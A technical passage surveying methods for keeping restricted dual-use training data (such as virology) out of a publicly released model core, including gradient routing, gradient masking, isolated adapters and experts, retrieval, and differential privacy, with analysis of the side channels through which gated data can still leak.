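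Gradient clipping can connect parameters that are otherwise separate. To keep training stable, developers often scale the gradient down when its total length exceeds a limit, such as the 1.0 that Roland and colleagues use. Suppose a step includes both general and gated text, the core's gradient has length 1, and the module's has length 2.4. The core's gradient would not be clipped on its own, but the combined length is √(1² + 2.4²) = 2.6, so clipping the whole network at once divides the core's gradient by 2.6. The gated text therefore changes the core without contributing any gradient to it. Clipping the core and the modules separately prevents this.

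The amount of gated text can affect the core even if its content doesn't. Many training programs lower the learning rate according to a count of all batches, so extra gated batches change the learning rate for general ones. Roland and colleagues also hold total compute fixed when they compare methods, so more training on gated text leaves less compute for the core. To make the proof apply, a developer can set the core's schedule in advance and count only the core's steps.

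If one random number generator shuffles general and gated documents together, adding a virology paper changes the order of the general documents and produces a different core. This need not violate the no-influence formula, since the general documents are still in a random order. But if the seed is public, someone with the general text and a guess at the gated text could in principle test the guess by repeating the run and checking whether it produces the same core. Using separate generators for the core and the modules prevents this.

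Gated data can influence the core before training starts. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually has a vocabulary learned from sample text. If the sample includes virology papers, the vocabulary may contain technical terms that anyone with the core can read. For their dual-use experiments, Roland and colleagues took an existing tokenizer built for another model, which avoids the problem unless its makers used the same papers. Removing duplicates from the whole corpus at once is another risk, since a general page may disappear only because it resembles a gated one. The proof also takes the labels as given, so it doesn't cover a virology paper that someone has labelled as general text.

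Developers choose settings such as the learning rate by comparing trial runs. If they compare them on gated validation text, that text influences the core, so the no-influence claim is strictly false. But choosing by virology scores among eight cores that are otherwise independent of the gated text, for example, conveys at most three bits about it. That would raise an attacker's chance of guessing a random six-digit access code in the text from one in a million to at most eight in a million. Few developers would have reason to worry about this unless they repeat such choices many times.

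Training after pretraining can give gated data far more influence on the core. A developer might train the core to imitate the full model with its modules switched on (distillation), or have the full model write example answers for the core or rate its attempts. In each case the core learns from outputs that depend on the gated text. Even teaching the core to refuse virology questions requires examples of such questions, which a developer could easily take from the gated corpus. If all the examples and ratings come from sources that don't depend on the gated text, the induction also covers the later training.

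### Choosing and combining modules

A model with several modules also needs a way to choose modules for each input and combine their outputs. Many mixture-of-experts models, in which each block contains several alternative MLP layers called experts, use a trained router for this. Training the router on all the data breaks the proof, even if the developer later deletes the restricted expert.

For example, suppose that the router stores a list of numbers r_j for each expert j and represents the input as a list x. It computes a score r_j · x for each expert, then converts the scores into probabilities p_j. If the developer trains it to recognise which domain a text comes from, a virology example raises the virology expert's score and lowers all the others. With learning rate η, the numbers for a medicine expert change as follows:

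r_med ← r_med − η · p_med · x

Deleting the virology expert and its own list does not undo this change. A user who never had access to virology might notice that the router sends certain technical terms away from the medicine expert, and infer something about the restricted text.

Tiwari and colleagues divide the task of preventing such leaks into isolating the parameters, choosing experts securely and combining them securely. To isolate the parameters, they keep those of a public language model fixed and add a small adapter for each domain, which they train only on that domain's text.

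The system can choose among the experts in three ways. If the user names the input's domain, the system looks up how well each accessible expert predicted held-out text from that domain, or refuses the request if the user may not access the domain. Otherwise, it can convert the beginning of the input into a list of 768 numbers and compare it with an average list for each accessible domain. It also favours domains with more training text, measuring each domain's share against accessible domains only, because a share of the whole dataset would reveal something about the restricted part.

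The third method first groups similar domains into clusters, which saves time when there are very many domains. Tiwari and colleagues recompute each cluster's centre from accessible domains for every query, and they present the method as satisfying non-interference. But they form the clusters in advance from all domains, including those the user may not access. A change to a restricted domain could therefore move two permitted domains into different clusters and change which experts answer a query. Strict non-interference seems to fail unless the developer fixes the clusters without using restricted text.

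The system combines the chosen experts by weighting each according to the probability it gave to the text so far. If one of two experts gave the text three times the probability that the other did, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The calculation needs no training and leaves out inaccessible experts, so they cannot affect the result.

Tiwari and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, an older language model, with 50 Reddit forums standing in for restricted domains. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better. Access to all 50 domains reduced perplexity by about 38 per cent compared with the public model alone, and access to only one reduced it by 11.5 per cent on average. Fine-tuning an insecure model on all the forums together reduced it by 48 per cent.

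In a test with 10,000 domains, the system increased latency by at most 1.9 per cent, but it ran three experts in parallel on three graphics processors, so it used about three times as much computing power. Averaging the experts' parameters into a single expert would avoid the extra computation, but would reduce perplexity by 29 per cent instead of 38.

Another result suggests that non-interference may not keep knowledge out. When Tiwari and colleagues withheld the forum that a test text came from but left many others accessible, the improvement was only slightly smaller. The remaining experts could almost make up for the missing one, although the withheld forum's text had not influenced them.

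### Experts from separate data owners

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea at a larger scale, so that organisations can contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. They first train a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner then copies the model's MLP layers and trains the copy on their own text, while the original MLP layers and the shared attention layers stay frozen. Combining the public model with seven of these trained copies, called experts, gives a 37-billion-parameter model. The seven datasets were stand-ins for closed data, including news, Reddit posts and mathematics.

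FlexOlmo has a router, but each expert has its own row of numbers in it. Each data owner trains their expert's row against only the frozen row for the public expert, and never sees another owner's text or expert. To remove the news data, the developer deletes the news expert and its row. Nothing left in the model was trained using either one, so the proof applies to this basic design, provided that nobody used the closed datasets to select the public text or to choose settings for the shared model.

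Shi and colleagues also describe an optional step that improves the router but breaks the guarantee. For each closed dataset, they train a classifier to find public documents that resemble it. They then merge all the experts and tune every row of the router, including the public one, on those documents and other public text. Although all this text is public, the closed datasets determined which documents to include, and the closed experts' outputs affected the tuning. If the developer later deletes the news expert, for example, the remaining rows still reflect the news data. Repeating the tuning without the news expert and the documents chosen for it would restore the guarantee.

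Leaving the step out lowers the average benchmark score only slightly, from 47.8 to 46.7 for a version with four experts and from 52.4 to 51.3 for the full version with eight. How much isolation as a whole lowers the score depends on the comparison. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on the same four datasets scored 51.5 with about twice the training compute, but 46.3 with the same compute and half the data.

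The proof protects people's data only from users who don't have the relevant expert. Shi and colleagues gave several models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted a document as extracted if any of ten continuations nearly matched it. The extraction rate was 1.6 per cent for a model trained directly on the mathematics data and 0.7 per cent for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert. The public model had never seen the data but still had a rate of 0.1 per cent, probably because some openings have a predictable continuation.

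In an older design, *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022), the developer trains a "seed" model on mixed text, then trains a separate copy of it for each domain. The system averages the copies' predictions. The paper says that deleting a copy guarantees that its data will never influence later predictions, but notes that models forget a domain only if the seed model's training left it out. If the seed model trained on virology, every copy inherits some knowledge of virology.

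Leaving virology out of the seed isn't always enough. When Li and colleagues add domains in later rounds, they start each new copy from a weighted average of existing ones. A legal model might therefore be built partly from the virology model, and deleting the virology model would not remove that influence. They also use sample text to estimate how much weight each copy should get, comparing all the copies at once, so the developer has to recalculate those weights after a deletion. The guarantee holds for copies made directly from a filtered seed, if the system combines their predictions using only the copies that remain.

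The proof fails if the developer averages the copies' parameters into one model and keeps only the result. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), a later variant, keeps the MLP layers as separate experts but averages the attention layers and then fine-tunes the combined model. If one of four copies was trained on virology, it contributes a quarter of each averaged attention weight. Deleting the virology expert's MLP layers does not remove that contribution or anything the model learned in the final fine-tuning.

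### Adapters on a filtered core

The simplest design to check is a filtered core with low-rank adapters, usually known as LoRA. A layer of the core multiplies its input x by a large matrix W. The adapter adds a correction, so that the output becomes

Wx + BAx

where A and B are much smaller matrices. If W has 1,600 rows and 1,600 columns, it contains 2.56 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 needs 51,200. The developer trains A and B on the gated text and leaves W alone. Switching off the adapter gives back exactly Wx.

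Roland and colleagues compare GRAM with this design. They train the core on general text, freeze it, and then train an adapter for each restricted domain on a mixture of gated and general text. Including general text is harmless because training the adapters doesn't change the core. The main obstacle to a strict proof in their setup is that the core and adapters share a compute budget, so time spent on adapters shortens the core's training. Setting the length of the core's training in advance would solve this.

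The developer also has to freeze everything outside the adapters, including the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) and the normalisation layers. Keeping an untouched copy of W is important too, because developers sometimes add BA to W to make the model run faster, and rounding errors may mean that subtracting BA later doesn't restore W exactly.

Many adapter systems start from a model that someone else has already trained. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) keeps separate adapters for different groups of documents, so that an organisation can restrict access to a group or delete it. This can isolate a company's internal documents, which the original model presumably never saw. Like other methods that cover only fine-tuning data, it cannot isolate virology that the original model already learned. For dual-use knowledge, the frozen core therefore has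 to be trained on filtered data.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that strict separation is impractical because restricted knowledge and general abilities are so entangled that dividing up a model's parameters would degrade it. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to remove virology from a finished model. A frozen core avoids it because the core was never trained on the gated text and has nothing to remove. The core still misses the general skills it would have learned from that text, but this doesn't affect the proof that the text had no influence on it.

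### Retrieval

A developer can also keep restricted text out of the weights by using a retrieval system, which stores the text in a database. When a user asks a question, the system finds relevant passages that the user is allowed to read and adds them to the model's input. Wutschitz and colleagues used two collections of scientific articles to compare this approach with fine-tuning separate models for different groups of users. Both approaches satisfied strict non-interference, but retrieval gave the most useful results and worked better with many users and changing permissions. A developer can withdraw a document from a retrieval system by changing its permissions, but must retrain a module to remove a document from it.

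The proof is also shorter, because no training step uses the restricted text. Only the search still needs checking. The system has to apply the user's permissions before it ranks the passages, and restricted passages must not affect the ranking. Some search engines, for example, give more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection. Restricted documents can then change the order of the permitted results by changing how common a word appears to be.

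Tiwari and colleagues expect developers to need both methods. Retrieval works well for adding a few facts, but the retrieved passages take up space in the input and increase the computation needed for each answer. They expect fine-tuning to be better for absorbing a large body of text or combining knowledge from several fields. They also point out that retrieval often works better after fine-tuning the search model and the language model for the task. If the developer uses restricted text for that fine-tuning, the text enters the weights and the developer needs isolated modules again.

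## Where gradient-routed pretraining departs from exact isolation

The proof for a frozen core works because the core never learns from gated text, but GRAM's core learns from some of it. Roland and colleagues allowed this because it improved the model's scores on general text and on the restricted domains a user is allowed to have. Two settings control how much the core learns from gated text. The proof could apply if both were zero, but the paper reports no such run.

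### GRAM's training rule

GRAM places small MLP modules alongside the ordinary MLP in every block of the transformer. With N − 1 gated domains, the output of such a layer is

h_out = m₁ · E₁(h_in) + m₂ · E₂(h_in) + … + m_N · E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core's MLP, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is a switch set to 0 or 1, and m₁ is always 1. Deleting the virology module has the same effect as setting its switch to 0. In the 800-million-parameter model, the core's MLP has 6,400 neurons per layer and each module has 640. The core also includes the attention layers, the embeddings and everything else the configurations share.

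The label on a training batch determines which parts make the prediction and which parts learn from it:

- On a gated batch, the core and the matching module predict together. The module always learns from the batch, and the core also learns from it with probability p_as.
- On a general batch, the core always predicts and learns. With probability p_cr, a randomly chosen module joins in and learns too.

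In the experiments with dual-use text, p_as was 0.5 and p_cr was 0.2. With children's stories, they were 0.3 and 0.5.

A third setting controls how often training samples gated text. The 800-million-parameter run sampled virology at three times its share of the corpus. If that means about three passes over 40 million tokens, with half the batches updating the core, the core learned from roughly 40 × 3 × 0.5 = 60 million tokens of virology, counting repeats. A given passage would then have only about a one-in-eight chance (0.5³) of never updating the core.

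### Why both probabilities must be zero

Write θ for the core's parameters, φ for a module's parameters and η for the learning rate. Ignoring the details of the optimizer, the core can change in three ways:

- on a gated batch g, with probability p_as: θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ loss(g; θ, φ)
- on a general batch r, with probability p_cr: θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ loss(r; θ, φ)
- on a general batch r, otherwise: θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ loss(r; θ)

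The first update uses the gated text directly, so p_as has to be zero. The second uses only general text, but it also depends on φ, which the module learned from gated text. The core therefore adjusts to what the module has learned, so p_cr has to be zero as well. Only the third update meets the proof's requirement that updates depend solely on the core and the retained text.

A toy model shows how much the second update can reveal. Suppose that the model predicts θ when the module is off and θ + φ when it is on, and that the right answer on general text is always 0. Gated text holds φ at +1 or −1, depending on a secret bit. Let the loss be half the squared error, so that the gradient for θ is simply the prediction. With p_as = 0 and p_cr = 0.2, the average gradient on general text is

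0.8 · θ + 0.2 · (θ + φ) = θ + 0.2 · φ

θ settles near −0.2 · φ, where the average training update to it is zero. Although the core has never learned from a gated batch and the developer deletes the module before release, anyone with the core can still recover the secret bit from the sign of θ.

An attacker would find it much harder to recover anything so neatly from a real network, but no theorem limits how much they could get. If both probabilities were zero, the core would be the same as one trained on general text alone, provided the developer also closed the side channels through the optimizer, gradient clipping and training schedule.

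Roland and colleagues varied each probability separately on the children's stories. They held p_cr at 0.5 while changing p_as, and held p_as at 0.3 while changing p_cr, so neither series includes the setting with both at zero.

Another of their experiments comes close to it. At 100 million parameters, they trained a core on general text, froze it, and trained GRAM-style MLP modules on top. This model has GRAM's architecture and can have the frozen core's guarantee, although the training happens in two phases instead of alternating. It performed much like low-rank adapters trained on a frozen core. Replacing GRAM's MLP modules with low-rank adapters also made little difference. The scores therefore seem to depend on the training rule rather than the kind of module.

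### Gradients that mix within a step

Gradient accumulation may cause the core to learn from more gated text than p_as implies. A large batch doesn't fit in memory, so the program splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and then takes one step. Suppose one micro-batch contains virology that the core should ignore, and the next contains general text. If the program simply adds up the core's gradients from both, it can no longer separate them, and the core learns from the virology.

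The paper describes two ways to prevent this. Under "uniform accumulation", every micro-batch in a step has the same label and updates the same parts. Under "heterogeneous accumulation", a step can include different kinds of text, but for each micro-batch the program freezes the parts that should not learn from it. In the series from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the largest GRAM model was trained with the heterogeneous method and the smaller ones with the uniform method.

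By that definition, uniform accumulation shouldn't mix general and gated gradients. But Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's worse scores under uniform accumulation to gradients from general micro-batches entering the modules' updates, though they had not confirmed this. These two descriptions seem incompatible. If mixing did occur, gated gradients could have reached the core on steps when it was supposed to be frozen.

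They call this direction of mixing "largely benign" because the core already learns from many gated batches by design. That is reasonable if the aim is a good compute ratio. But if a developer sets p_as to zero and wants a proof that gated knowledge stays out of the core, a single mixed step would invalidate it.

### How the public descriptions differ

Anthropic's summary for general readers describes a stricter method. In its main text, only the virology module can learn from virology text, while the general-purpose weights are "temporarily frozen". That corresponds to p_as = 0, but the experiments with dual-use text used 0.5. The summary also describes the model as learning from general text in the usual way, and omits that a module sometimes takes part.

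The technical blog post by Roland and colleagues is much closer to the paper. They explain that training updates the specialised weights more often than the general ones and only sometimes freezes the general ones entirely. They also mention the random modules on general text.

AE Studio makes the strongest claim in a newsletter, calling the capability "verifiably absent" from versions with the weights deleted. The no-influence proof does not cover the tested models, though someone who had read only the newsletter and the summary could reasonably think it did. Even a proof that covered them would not show that the capability was absent.

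### The measured price of isolation

The experiments with children's stories show what the core gains by learning from gated text. The figures below are compute ratios for models of about 26 million parameters. For removed topics, a lower ratio is better.

| Method | General text | Retained topics | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, p_as = 0, p_cr = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| GRAM, p_as = 0.3, p_cr = 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
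| GRAM, p_as = 1, p_cr = 0.5 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| Filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Frozen core with adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Raising p_as from 0 to 1 improves the score on general text by 0.07 and on retained topics by 0.16. It also raises the score on removed topics by 0.20, which is a large loss of isolation.

At p_as = 0.3, GRAM's score on removed topics almost equals that of the filtered models. At p_as = 0, it is well below theirs, although the filtered models learned nothing from the removed topics either. This is probably because GRAM's core is a somewhat weaker model in general. Its MLP has 1,856 neurons per layer instead of 2,048, and it is trained alongside a random module on half of its general batches. What it learns from gated text at p_as = 0.3 may roughly make up for that weakness. If so, the close match with filtering is partly the result of two offsetting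 differences and is poor evidence that the gated text had little effect.

Setting p_cr to zero hurts performance on general text for users who have a module switched on. With p_as at 0.3 and p_cr at 0, the core scored 0.98 on general text by itself but only 0.87 with a module on, because the modules had never trained on general text and interfered with the core. For p_cr between 0.4 and 0.8, both scores were about 0.93. At p_cr = 1, the core had come to depend on having a module present, and its score without one fell to 0.79.

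Setting p_cr = 0 would therefore work well for the public, who get the core without modules, but vetted users would have a worse model for everyday text. A developer could probably fix much of this by letting the module, but not the core, learn from the general batches on which both are active. The proof allows this, and the adapters in the table already train this way on a mixture of gated and general text.

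Raising p_cr from 0 to 1 also lowered the score on removed topics from 0.77 to 0.71. By the paper's measure this is better removal, but raising p_cr makes the core depend more on weights learned from gated text. So a lower score on removed topics does not necessarily mean that gated text had less influence.

### Larger models and frozen cores

Keeping the core frozen hurt performance on the children's stories, where the adapter model scored only 0.84 on general text. With four of 48 topics gated, the adapters needed much of the compute budget they shared with the core. Shifting compute towards the core raised the score on general text from 0.82 to 0.90 but lowered it on retained topics from 1.06 to 0.90.

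In the dual-use experiments, gated text was only 1 per cent of the general text, and the disadvantage mostly disappeared. At 800 million parameters, GRAM and the frozen core with adapters both nearly matched filtering on general, retained and removed text. Filtering scored 0.99 on general text but needed a separate training run for each of the five configurations. With the virology component switched on, GRAM scored about 0.98 on virology and the adapter model about 0.95.

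A smaller comparison, at 200 million parameters, shows the tradeoff more clearly. With heterogeneous accumulation, GRAM scored 0.99 on general text, 1.11 on retained domains and 0.69 on removed ones. The adapter model scored 0.94, 0.90 and 0.61, so it removed the restricted domains more thoroughly but did somewhat worse on general text and retained domains. These are single runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

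Both methods stayed close to filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but Roland and colleagues ran each of the two largest sizes only once. GRAM's score on retained virology was also unusually high at 5 billion, which they attribute to changing the accumulation method without reducing how often gated text appeared. At every size, the comparison covers only the configuration that keeps virology.

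These results favour freezing the core for a developer who wants a public core that provably excludes gated knowledge. At this share of gated text, doing so reduces measured performance only slightly. The paper warns, though, that the small amount of gated text and the single pass through the data suit low-rank adapters. They may do less well with more gated text or longer fine-tuning.

GRAM has a clearer advantage when one user needs several domains. With all four modules on, its virology score stayed about the same as with the virology module alone, even though training never switched on all four together. Adding several adapters to the frozen core made performance worse in every category. Roland and colleagues don't have a clear explanation for the difference. Training a separate adapter for each combination of domains would avoid adding adapters together, but four domains would require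 eleven more adapters. Combining adapters doesn't affect the public core, which runs with none switched on.

### Selective gradient masking

GRAM builds on gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in 2024. Their version blocks the gradient from gated text as it passes backwards through some of the network's layers. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, layers without a block still learn from all the text, and even in a blocked layer, gated text still updates the parameters that produce the layer's final output. The method also disturbs the gradients for the rest of the network. By the end of training, the resulting model performed about as well on Wikipedia text as a filtered model did a fifth of the way through training.

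*Beyond Data Filtering* introduces a stricter version called SGTM (selective gradient masking). The developer reserves a few parts of each block for the gated subject, for example one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons. On text labelled as gated, the program computes all the gradients but sets the core's gradients to zero before the optimizer uses them. On text labelled as general, it switches the reserved parts off. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

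SGTM treats labelled text much as GRAM does with both probabilities at zero. But it has a third category for unlabelled text, on which every part of the model predicts and learns. If some of that text belongs to the gated subject, the core learns from it directly.

The core can pick up gated content from unlabelled text even when the labels are perfect. One experiment used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the gated subject. Under perfect labelling, the developers marked all the Spanish as gated but treated 75 per cent of the English as unlabelled, so the Spanish neurons were active while the core learned from most of the English. This is the same indirect route as GRAM's p_cr, with a probability of 1 on the unlabelled batches. In the Wikipedia experiment, 90 per cent of the text outside biology was unlabelled.

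Gated knowledge can also reach the served core through shared parameters. In the bilingual experiment, both languages updated the embeddings, because Spanish uses many tokens that English doesn't. The core keeps those embeddings, so it keeps something learned directly from labelled Spanish. In the Wikipedia experiment, the standard version shielded the embeddings from labelled biology, but the paper's notes on parameters treat the normalisation layers as shared.

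Momentum could also reveal when gated batches occurred, because AdamW goes on moving the core even when its gradient is zero. With the paper's settings of 0.9 and 0.95 for the two averages, a step with a zero gradient repeats about

0.9 / √0.95 ≈ 92 per cent

of the core's previous adjustment, leaving aside weight decay and changes in the learning rate. At the peak learning rate used for the stories, weight decay also shrinks the parameters by 0.05 per cent.

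It is unclear whether this happened in practice. The published rule zeroes the gradients and then applies the optimizer, which would have this effect. But Roland and colleagues credit the same paper with the idea of separate optimizers, which would avoid the problem if the core's optimizer skipped gated batches.

### Measuring SGTM's leakage

*Beyond Data Filtering* goes further than the GRAM paper in trying to measure how much gated text gets into the core. The researchers trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus various amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. They then trained SGTM models with some of the Spanish unlabelled, deleted the reserved parameters, and found how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. They define leakage as

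leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens in ordinary training / unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM training

In one run, 20 per cent of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After deletion, the core's loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is the ratio of the second token count to the first, about 0.7 per cent. Under the same definition, filtering has a leakage of 100 per cent, because a filtered model learns from unlabelled Spanish as it does from any other text.

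The researchers tested models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters. Leakage fell as the models grew, and in the largest it stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled. It fell even though the researchers kept the number of reserved neurons and attention heads constant, which made them a smaller share of the larger models. This trend is weak evidence for how leakage would behave in models a thousand times larger.

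A low figure also doesn't rule out leaked secrets. An access code takes up only a few tokens, and the core in the example performed as if it had seen nearly a million. The measure averages loss over a whole language, so it can't show whether the core learned a particular passage. It is also undefined when all the Spanish is labeled, because its denominator is then zero. Gated content can still reach the core in that case, through the shared embeddings and through the English batches on which the reserved parts are active.

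Gradient measurements also give reason for caution. The researchers took a model trained with perfect labels, switched off the masking, and compared how strongly each language would change each part of the model. Spanish had a much stronger effect than English on the reserved parameters, but the two had effects of similar size on the core, with English only slightly stronger. The researchers suggest that the direction of these changes may explain why so little Spanish ends up in the core, but they leave that question for later work.

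Strict masking also makes the model less useful to vetted users. Before any deletion, the standard Wikipedia model performed on biology like an ordinary model trained with 85 per cent less compute. This compute penalty was 30 per cent in a looser version, which had more reserved neurons and let biology text update the embeddings and the final part of each MLP layer. After deletion, the looser version's biology penalty was 88 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for the standard version and 95 per cent for a model trained without biology articles. As with GRAM, letting gated text update the shared parameters made the complete model more useful but weakened the separation.

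### A backbone that learns from everything

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, don't try to shield the shared parameters. Their models, called NULLs, have a "backbone" of neurons that is active on every document and a pool of "sink" neurons that are each active on only some documents. A random number generator, seeded with the name of a source such as a Wikipedia article, picks the sinks for that source. To make the model forget the source, the developer stops using those sinks or sets their parameters to zero.

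The backbone learns from every source, so in GRAM's terms p_as is always 1. Ghosal and colleagues rely on competition between backbone and sink neurons. Suppose only one article mentions a fact. The backbone receives a gradient for that fact, but updates from millions of other articles keep disturbing what it has learned. The article's sinks are subject to far less interference, so they learn the fact first. Once they predict it well, the gradient for the fact becomes small, and other updates wear away whatever the backbone had learned about it.

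This is a plausible explanation of why article-specific facts collect in the sinks, but the paper gives no bound on what stays in the backbone. The earlier toy model with the parameter 0.0000027 · Y showed that later training can shrink a trace almost to nothing without removing it.

Articles don't have fully separate sinks either. In the main experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks per layer. Each of about 6 million articles used 100 sinks, so each sink served about 75,000 articles. In a given layer, two articles shared 1.25 sinks on average and had about a 72 per cent chance of sharing at least one. If the developer stops using only one article's set, most of the neurons in that set remain in use for other articles.

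The test results are nevertheless good. Ghosal and colleagues measured the ratio of the model's probability of giving the right answer to a question to its probability of giving plausible wrong ones. Switching off an article's sinks greatly reduced this ratio for facts that a model retrained without the article could not predict, but hardly changed it for facts that also appeared in other articles. In a second experiment, switching off the sinks for the Harry Potter books gave about the same loss on the books' text as training without the books.

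When the researchers made the sets of sinks overlap more, the model differed slightly more from the retrained one, which they interpret as a small leak into the shared neurons. The evidence that NULLs match retraining is therefore empirical, and it covers sources as small as one article. GRAM and frozen-core designs would need a separate module for each of the 6 million articles.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

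*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient masking to models that have already learned the restricted material. Its method, REX, is for mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, REX copies the eight experts used most for restricted text relative to general text, and scales down the originals to weaken the knowledge stored in them.

Training then continues on both kinds of text. Restricted text updates the new experts, and general text updates the old ones. Both update the router, and extra terms in the loss encourage it to send restricted text to the new experts. The attention layers and embeddings stay frozen. Finally, the developer deletes the new experts and their rows in the router.

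The original model learned from the restricted text during pretraining, so none of that text's influence is isolated from the start. Freezing the attention layers preserves any knowledge they already contain, and copying an expert leaves the original in place. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the knowledge remains after the deletion, so they then apply RMU, an established unlearning method. RMU adjusts the remaining parameters so that restricted text produces internal representations close to a fixed random direction.

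Their results show how much each step contributes. The table gives accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge where guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Model | Original | New experts deleted | After RMU as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% |

Deleting the experts removed about a third of the above-chance accuracy in the first two models and a sixth in Gemma 4. Most of the total reduction came from RMU, which uses restricted text to change parameters that the public model keeps. RMU therefore lowers the score but adds to the restricted text's influence on the public model.

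The new experts hold much of the restricted knowledge. Putting them back into the cleaned Qwen model raised its score from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent, and deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts from Intern-S2 made almost no difference. After further fine-tuning, REX also scored lower than every rival unlearning method that had not already badly damaged the model's general abilities. It could be useful to a developer who can't afford to pretrain again. But finding the knowledge in the deleted experts doesn't rule out that the remaining ones hold some of it too.

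## What differential privacy and certified unlearning can bound

GRAM's core learns from some gated text, so that text influences it, but a theorem might still limit how much. Two kinds of theorem from privacy research could do this. Differential privacy limits the influence of each training record in advance, and certified unlearning limits what remains of a record after someone deletes it. Both can give meaningful limits for single records, but getting a meaningful limit for a whole domain is much harder.

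### Differential privacy

A training recipe A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible models:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This is the formula for bounded influence, with a single record in place of the gated corpus. A "record" can be a sentence, a document or everything one person wrote, and the developer has to specify which.

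As with bounded influence, this limits how well an attacker can guess a secret. If only one record gives any clue to a secret chosen at random from N possibilities, then

Pr[the guess is right] ≤ e^ε/N + δ

For a six-digit access code and a negligible δ, the bound is 2.7 in a million at ε = 1 and 7.4 in a million at ε = 2. It becomes useless when ε reaches ln N, which is 13.8 here.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues list two further properties that matter here. First, the guarantee survives post-processing, so nothing anyone later does with the model can weaken it unless they use the protected data again. Second, the constants add up, so if someone releases two results from the same data, with constants ε₁ and ε₂, the pair has a constant of at most ε₁ + ε₂.

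### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). It changes the ordinary gradient step as follows:

1. The program draws a random batch, including each record with the same small probability.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record and shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
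3. It adds up the shortened gradients, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the total for each parameter.
4. It divides the result by the expected batch size and updates the parameters.
5. An accounting program calculates ε and δ for the whole run.

For example, if three records have gradients of length 0.5, 2 and 10 and C is 1, the shortened lengths are 0.5, 1 and 1. Removing any one record then changes the sum by at most 1, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. Every step that uses a record reveals a little about it. But each record is absent from most batches, and outsiders can't tell which batches include it, so the accounting program can calculate a smaller ε.

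Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter Google model entirely with DP-SGD. They call it the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with a formal differential privacy guarantee. The guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps, with an average of 517,989 sequences per batch and σ = 0.614. The 13-trillion-token corpus contains about 12.7 billion sequences, so each had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in any given batch and was used about four times on average.

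The noise made the model considerably worse. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2 per cent, compared with 39.8 per cent for a non-private Google model of the same size and 6.0 per cent for the much older GPT-2. Sinha and colleagues estimate that it is about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. But the protection does seem to work. When they gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, while all the non-private models in the same family reproduced some.

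The guarantee doesn't cover the tokenizer, which Sinha and colleagues took from earlier models and describe as non-private. It also treats repeated sequences as separate records, although the sampling could include a document up to seven times. A secret in a repeated document therefore has less protection than ε = 2 suggests, as the table shows for a six-digit code.

| Sequences containing the code | Total ε | Highest chance that one guess is right |
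|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 in a million |
| 3 | 6 | 403 in a million |
| 5 | 10 | 2.2 per cent |
| 7 | 14 | no limit |

### From one sequence to a whole domain

The totals in the table come from a rule known as group privacy. Let D₀ be the full dataset, D₁ the same dataset with one gated sequence removed, D₂ with two removed, and so on. Applying the definition twice gives

Pr[A(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) · δ

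After k removals, the constants are

ε_k = k · ε and δ_k = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

Huang and Canonne (2023) prove in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* that the constants grow in the same way when a developer carries out k deletion requests one after another.

GRAM's virology corpus has about 39,000 sequences. If its core had VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 per sequence, ε for the whole domain would be about 78,000. Even without the δ term, the permitted factor of e^78,000 would not limit the probability of guessing a random secret unless the secret was longer than about 112,000 bits.

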